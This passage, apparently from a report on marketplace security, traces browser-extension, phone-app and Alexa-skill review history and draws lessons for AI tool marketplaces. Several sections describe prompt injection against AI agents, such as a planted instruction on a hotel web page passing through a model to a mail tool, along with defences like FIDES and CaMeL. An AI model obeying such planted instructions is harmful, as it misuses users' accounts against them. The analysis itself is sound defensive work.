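Mozilla's Nick Nguyen accepted the findings and said Firefox would start sandboxing extensions later that year, according to CMSWire's *Firefox Extensions Are Malware Magnets*. Mozilla had already announced a replacement for the old system about six months before the paper appeared, in *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015). The new system, WebExtensions, was more restricted and largely compatible with Chrome's. Mozilla wanted to protect users from spyware, speed up review and let Firefox run web pages in separate processes.

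The objections were stronger than those to signing, because many extensions depended on deep access to Firefox. Mozilla acknowledged that developers could not yet rebuild some of them with the new system. One user called the plan "suicidal". A commenter on Palant's (2015) post *Missing a rationale for WebExtensions* argued that the existing extensions were Firefox's one key benefit. Mozilla went ahead, and Firefox 57, released in November 2017, accepted only WebExtensions, as Mozilla (2017) had announced.

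The new system also changed when people reviewed extensions. In September 2017, Mozilla began publishing WebExtensions after automatic checks, and human reviewers examined the riskiest ones afterwards. Mozilla's reason was that the restricted system was less likely to cause security problems (Mozilla, 2017). Human review can now happen at any time, sometimes before publication, according to Mozilla's *What does review rejection mean to users?*. Extensions with very many users need approval before publication, so reviewers spend their time where a mistake would affect the most people.

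### Chrome's later restrictions

In June 2018, Google announced the end of inline installation, which had let websites offer Chrome extensions through a button on their own pages. Google said most complaints about unwanted extensions came from confusing or deceptive uses of these buttons. Users would have to install from the Chrome Web Store, where they could read the full listing. Honest developers lost a convenient way to attract users but did not have to rewrite their extensions.

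That October, Chrome 70 let users limit an extension to chosen websites or require a click before it could read a page. When Google announced the controls, it cited both malicious and accidental misuse of broad site access. By default, Chrome still grants an extension the site access it requests at installation, so the controls protect only people who use them. They also work poorly for some extensions, such as ad blockers, which aren't much use if they need a click on every page.

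Google published a draft of Manifest V3, its current rules for extensions, in late 2018. The rules require all the code an extension runs to be in the package that Google reviews, though the extension may still download data. Google gave security, privacy and performance as its reasons for Manifest V3.

Ad-blocker developers objected mainly to a different part of Manifest V3. The old interface let an ad blocker examine every request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Now most extensions must give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and the browser does the blocking. Google reported in 2019 that 42% of malicious extensions had used the old interface. Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, replied that fixed rules could not reproduce all of uBlock Origin's methods and that the proposed limit of 30,000 rules was too low even for one popular filter list.

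The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted the security benefit because extensions could still watch requests they could no longer block directly. This is a strong objection, since watching requests is enough to collect someone's browsing history. Google raised the rule limit but kept the restriction on direct blocking. Firefox supports Manifest V3 and still has the old blocking interface, so uBlock Origin works there, while Chrome users have a less capable version.

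Google now lets developers update "safe" fixed rules without another review, and the changes go live within minutes. This works because the browser strictly limits what such a rule can do. A tool description has no comparable limit, because a model might obey any sentence in it.

The changes that required developers to rewrite their extensions took the longest:

| Change | Announced | Early target | Enforced |
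|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox requires signing | February 2015 | Third quarter of 2015 | August 2016 |
| Firefox accepts only WebExtensions | August 2015 | August 2016 to February 2017 | November 2017 |
| Chrome ends inline installation | June 2018 | December 2018 | December 2018 |
| Chrome runs only Manifest V3 extensions | Late 2018 | January 2023 | October 2024 to mid-2025 |

Google reported in June 2019 that installations of malicious extensions had fallen by 89% since early 2018. This is better evidence than any AI marketplace has published about its own rules, but it doesn't show which measure worked, because Google both ended inline installation and hired many more reviewers during that period. Manifest V3 was not yet in force, so it can't explain the drop.

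### Approved extensions that turned harmful

Extensions can still turn harmful after people have used them safely for years. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into authorising a malicious application. This let the attacker publish updates to the company's Chrome extension, which had about 400,000 users. Cyberhaven reported that the harmful version passed the Chrome Web Store's review and stayed available for about a day. It was designed to steal login sessions, mainly from Facebook advertising accounts.

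The employee had multi-factor authentication turned on, but the attacker did not need to sign in as the employee. Code signing would not have helped either, because the update came through Cyberhaven's real store account. Requiring a second person to approve each release might have stopped the attack.

A publisher can also make a harmful change itself. In December 2025, Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a Chrome extension with about six million users, had been collecting its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. An update that July had added the collection and turned it on by default. Chrome installs updates automatically, so people who had chosen the extension for private browsing received the new code without taking any action. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection, but few existing users would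 have had a reason to reread it.

A sale can have the same effect. The developer of The Great Suspender, an extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it in 2020, which gave the new owner access to its users' browsers. Google removed it as malware in February 2021, when it had about two million users.

Manifest V3 would have clearly prohibited The Great Suspender's later use of remote scripts. It does much less against the other two cases, where the update itself contained the harmful code. A reviewer would have to notice the change within the package, and a VPN or security extension already has good reasons to inspect web traffic.

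### How far the comparison goes

The history of extensions changing after approval applies closely to AI tools. Postmark's imitator also added harmful code in an update, and AIR changed the content behind a skill without changing the skill itself. However, as Ren notes, extension developers upload their complete code, whereas ChatGPT's first plugins ran on outside servers. Google can compare two versions of an extension, but OpenAI can't do the same for a remote MCP server because it has no copy of the code. A ban on remote code would therefore exclude most of these servers, including legitimate ones.

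Browser makers can also disable a harmful extension on users' computers, as Mozilla did with its blocklist. A similar blocklist in AI hosts could have stopped the installed copies of postmark-mcp, which kept working after the developer deleted the package from npm.

Website-by-website permissions don't work as well for AI tools as for browser extensions. A browser can let an extension read a hotel's page but not the user's webmail, and text on the hotel page cannot change that. An AI host can set equally narrow permissions for a web reader and a mail tool, but an instruction planted on a web page can still pass through the model to the mail tool, as in the hotel attack.

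Isolated worlds have the same limit when applied to AI. Chrome's content scripts can all see the page they share, which is usually safe because ordinary scripts do not treat its text as commands. But a model may follow instructions in the text in its context, so IsolateGPT and FIDES also control how data moves between tools.

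## What phone app and voice assistant stores learned

Apple and Google both opened phone app stores in 2008. Apple reviewed every app before listing it, while Google let almost anyone publish and removed bad apps later. Google has since added many of the checks it initially lacked. Amazon's store for the Alexa voice assistant, which opened later, is the closest predecessor to today's AI tool marketplaces because its add-ons answered requests in ordinary language and usually ran on their developers' own servers.

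### Apple's review and Android's open start

*Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Apple's system worked at the time. An iPhone ran only code that Apple had signed, and Apple signed an app only after reviewing it. Unless users had disabled the phone's protections, a developer could not reach users by another route or alter an app after approval. Most apps received the same broad set of privileges and needed the user's permission for only a few things, such as access to location and contacts. Apple therefore depended heavily on its reviewers.

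Google required much less of developers. *TEAM JOCH vs. Android* (2011), a conference talk, notes that developers could sign up anonymously for Android Market, as the store was then called, for a $25 fee. They also signed their own apps. *Android Security Permissions* (2012) describes only basic checks and a "delete afterwards" strategy, which included a way to remove an app from phones that already had it. Android relied more on its permission lists, which few people read, according to the 2012 user study.

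In February 2012, Google announced Bouncer, an automated scanner that ran apps in a simulated phone and looked for harmful behaviour. Google said potentially malicious downloads had fallen by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, when Bouncer was already in use. That figure leaves out any malware Google failed to recognise. By March 2015, Google had added human review of apps before publication.

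Android 6.0, released in October 2015, made apps ask for permission when they needed access, as iPhone apps already did. Users no longer had to accept a whole list of permissions before installing an app, and they could deny it access to their contacts and still use its other features. The change applied only to apps built for the new version, so developers could put it off for a while.

In October 2018 Google went further and, with some exceptions, let only a user's default app for calls or texts request access to call logs or text messages. Google began removing apps that broke the rule in early 2019, and later reported that the number of apps with this access had fallen by 98%. That figure does not measure whether harm to users fell. Some honest developers lost features, and Google added exceptions for uses such as task automation.

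An AI marketplace could copy this rule by letting only mail tools request access to a mailbox, so fewer publishers would hold private data. The rule would not stop the hotel attack, which uses a legitimate mail tool.

Google's latest change is to verify developers' identities. When it announced the change in 2025, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps installed from the internet than in apps from its own store, and that verification would make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. They go global in January 2027, as Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, and will cover Samsung's store and several others as well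 as Google's.

Users will still be able to install an unverified developer's app, after extra steps and a 24-hour wait. The campaign Keep Android Open overlooks this route when it says there is "no opt-out". It also objects, with more reason, that developers who want to reach ordinary users must register with Google, accept its contract, pay a fee and hand over government ID, even if their apps never appear in Google's store. It is too early to know how much malware the rules will prevent.

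### An approved app that rearranged its own code

Wang and colleagues set out to show that an app could pass Apple's review and turn malicious later without any change to its signed code. They illustrate the method with a greeting card app that has good reasons to do each of the following:

1. Download cards from the developer's server.
2. Read the user's address book.
3. Send a card to the chosen friends.
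4. Report any failure to the server.

No path through this program sends the address book to the server, so a reviewer who traced every path would find nothing wrong. But the developer has planted a memory flaw in the download step. After approval, the server sends a specially made card that exploits the flaw and changes the order in which the app's own code runs. The app then reads the address book and jumps straight to the failure report, which sends the contacts to the server.

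For the live test, the researchers submitted a modified open-source news reader, which Apple approved after seven days. They installed it on their own devices, immediately withdrew it from the store and confirmed that nobody else had downloaded it. On iOS 6, then the current version, the app could secretly post tweets, record video, dial numbers and read the phone's device identifier.

One approval cannot show how often Apple's review failed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only a handful of malicious iPhone apps had ever been found. Their stronger point is that no method of analysing code can find every flaw in every program, and a developer can hide a planted flaw behind encrypted messages and unusual trigger conditions. Apple had quickly fixed an earlier trick for running unapproved code because it depended on one bug in iOS, but the new method didn't need such a bug.

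The researchers therefore called for security checks while apps run. Finer permissions would help less, since the greeting card app needs the address book anyway. One of Apple's own changes, made in iOS 6, was more effective. On iOS 5, the app could also secretly send emails and texts by directly calling the function behind the "Send" button. Apple then moved the message screen into a separate process that the app could not control, which stopped that attack. Zapier's login-protected confirmation followed the same principle.

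A publisher of AI tools can achieve the same result with much less skill. The publisher of a remote MCP server can replace the code, and an attacker who controls only a web page can try to change the order of an agent's steps by writing a sentence on it. Wang and colleagues considered a defence called control-flow integrity, which restricts a running program to paths worked out in advance. CaMeL's fixed plans do something similar for an agent.

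### One app acting for another

Android keeps apps apart but lets them send each other messages and requests. In 2011, *Permission Re-Delegation*, by Felt, Wang and colleagues, showed how an app without a permission could get an app that had it to act on its behalf. The phone's Settings app, for example, was a confused deputy, like the host in the hotel attack. It switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it a message, but it accepted the same message from any app. A game with no permissions could therefore turn off the Wi-Fi.

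The researchers examined 872 apps, mostly popular ones from Android Market. Of these, 320 (37%) had significant permissions and also accepted requests from other apps. That put them at risk, but the researchers looked for working attacks only in the 16 system apps that came with the phone. They succeeded with five (31%), using 15 separate flaws. None of the attacks were visible to the user. The researchers' search tool could not follow some kinds of code, so it probably missed other flaws.

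Checking each app's permissions separately could not catch two apps that combined their permissions by communicating with each other. The paper mentions Kirin, a tool that warned users against apps with dangerous combinations of permissions, much as Willison's rule does for agents. Kirin did not account for combinations across apps.

The proposed defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a request. If app *R* sends a request to app *D*, then *D* keeps only the permissions that both of them have:

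*P*(*D*) after the request = *P*(*D*) ∩ *P*(*R*).

If the game has no permissions, Settings has none while it handles the game's request, so the game can't use it to switch off the Wi-Fi. Where possible, Android would start a separate copy of an app for each such request, so that the copy the user was working with kept its permissions. In a modified version of Android, this defense stopped every attack the researchers had found.

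The new rule also interfered with legitimate cooperation between apps. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that served a particular beer, used another app to scan barcodes. Under the rule, Beer Cloud would have needed its own camera permission, although it never used the camera itself. The researchers suggested asking the user for temporary permission in such cases.

The 2011 paper deliberately excludes replies from the rule, so an app keeps its permissions when it receives one. For example, after a scan, Beer Cloud sent the beer's name and the user's location to its server to search for bars. The scanner had no permission to use location, so the search would have failed if the scanner's reply had reduced Beer Cloud's permissions. The paper acknowledges that a malicious reply could trick the app that receives it, but considers this uncommon.

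Attacks on an AI host usually arrive in replies. The hotel's web page, for example, reaches the model as a reply from the web reader. If the host applied the rule to replies and treated the page's author as having no permissions, it would lose access to the mailbox as soon as it read the page. This would block the attack, but it would also block a legitimate request to email a summary of the page to a colleague. An older design, history-based access control, reduces permissions after replies and lets developers restore them once they have checked the reply. Felt's team rejected it because developers might restore permissions automatically whenever something failed. Prudentia leaves a similar decision to users, who may be just as hasty.

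Android's developers confirmed and fixed several of the reported flaws but did not adopt IPC Inspection. Android 8.1, released in 2017, still had 86 system interfaces that could pass on access in this way. Since Android 12, released in 2021, developers have had to state explicitly whether certain parts of an app are open to other apps. This helps prevent accidental exposure, but an app that deliberately accepts requests from other apps must still check those requests.

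### Testing Alexa's certification

Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. It calls their add-ons skills, but they are voice apps, unlike the skills on ClawHub, which are folders of instructions. When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon's software identifies the skill they want, turns their words into a structured request and sends it to the skill's server. Amazon certified each skill before listing it, but could not inspect code on a developer's own server.

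Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, submitted 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, for instance by carrying advertisements or collecting children's names. Amazon certified 193 of them at the first attempt. For the other 41, the researchers added a counter so that the forbidden response came only after several sessions, and Amazon eventually certified all of those too. Google, which ran a similar store for its Assistant, did better:

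| Store | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The tests usually covered fewer than three of a skill's responses, so the counter hid the violation. But some skills broke a rule in their first response and still passed. One children's skill asked for a full name, and its tester, human or automated, entered full names, which then appeared in the researchers' database. Amazon still certified the skill, apparently relying on a form in which the developer had denied collecting personal information.

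The decisions were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected one skill containing hate speech twice, first citing a ban on hate speech in all skills and then a ban on it in children's skills, but approved the same content on the third attempt. One account submitted 20 rule-breaking skills in ten minutes and had them all approved the same day.

Most of these violations were less serious than stealing a user's email, and the researchers removed the forbidden content once a skill was approved. The test is still much better evidence about review than the single Jekyll app, because it covered 55 rules and hundreds of submissions. Users also expected better review. In the study's survey of 203 people, 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google Assistant users thought the company would definitely or probably detect inappropriate content.

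Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added certification checks. Google removed a children's app they had reported and paid them a bounty. After their report, Google also withdrew a setting that let a voice app capture anything a user said, but the study doesn't establish that the report was the reason.

### Names, permissions and changes in 90,194 skills

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries for their 2021 paper, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* In the US store, 9,948 skills had the same spoken name, which users say to start a skill, as at least one other, and 81 used "space facts". Since 2017, Alexa had automatically chosen and enabled a skill when a user said its name, so the user might not know which one Alexa had chosen.

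The researchers published two skills with the same name, about ten days apart. The newer one asked for the user's country, and Alexa chose it on all three fresh accounts. Across the store, Alexa tended to choose skills with more ratings, and Cheng's team had suggested that attackers could exploit this with fake reviews. But when 12 volunteers rated the older skill, Alexa did not switch to it. Skills may get more ratings because Alexa already chooses them more often.

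Publisher names were no more reliable. The researchers opened developer accounts as Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, and Amazon published their skills under those names, objecting only to "Philips". Amazon's review page for the fake Ring skill linked the name to Ring's real products. The copy of Postmark's mail server on npm later relied on the same kind of confusion about the publisher. The ownership checks in the MCP Registry and OpenAI's directory would have made these impersonations harder.

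Alexa passed speech to a skill only if it matched a pattern the developer had registered, and new patterns needed a new review. The researchers therefore registered a pattern for phone numbers in a trip-planning skill but gave the skill no reason to use it during certification. After approval, they changed the code on their server so that the skill asked for the user's number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Amazon did not recheck server code, and OpenAI's daily scan does not recheck it either.

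A skill could also bypass Alexa's permission system by asking users for their data aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues confirmed that 169 skills requested names, email addresses, phone numbers or locations without using the official permission, nearly all of them by voice. About 60% of these skills had no privacy policy. These skills were probably harmless, but they show that a permission on stored data offers little protection when a tool can get the same data in conversation. An AI tool can include a phone number among its inputs, and the model may fill it in from an earlier message without asking the user.

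These experiments show what an attacker could have done. When the researchers searched for skills with similar-sounding names, they found 85 suspicious pairs but no systematic malicious use. Some developers had reused the names of their own skills to attract more users. Amazon may already have removed the worst cases.

### What carries over to AI tools

Koc and colleagues cite the Alexa study as one of several cases in which marketplaces "repeatedly outgrow their trust infrastructure". Verified identity and central removal, two measures used by the older stores, should work for AI tools with few changes. Removal should work even better for remote tools, because a host can refuse to connect to a server that has turned harmful. Skills and local servers need something like Android's remote kill switch.

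The boundary between apps is much harder to reproduce. Android can apply a rule to a message from a game because the message passes through the operating system, which records which app sent it. Alexa also kept skills apart. It sent the user's words to the chosen skill and read the answer aloud, without treating that answer as a request to another skill. That may be why the Alexa studies mostly found ways to deceive users and did not report one skill hijacking another.

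Once a model has combined text from several tools, the AI host can no longer trace the text to its sender, so FIDES has to label the whole mixture untrusted. Felt's team rejected full tracking of data inside apps partly because they expected a "taint explosion", in which the system marks so much data as suspect that it blocks ordinary work.
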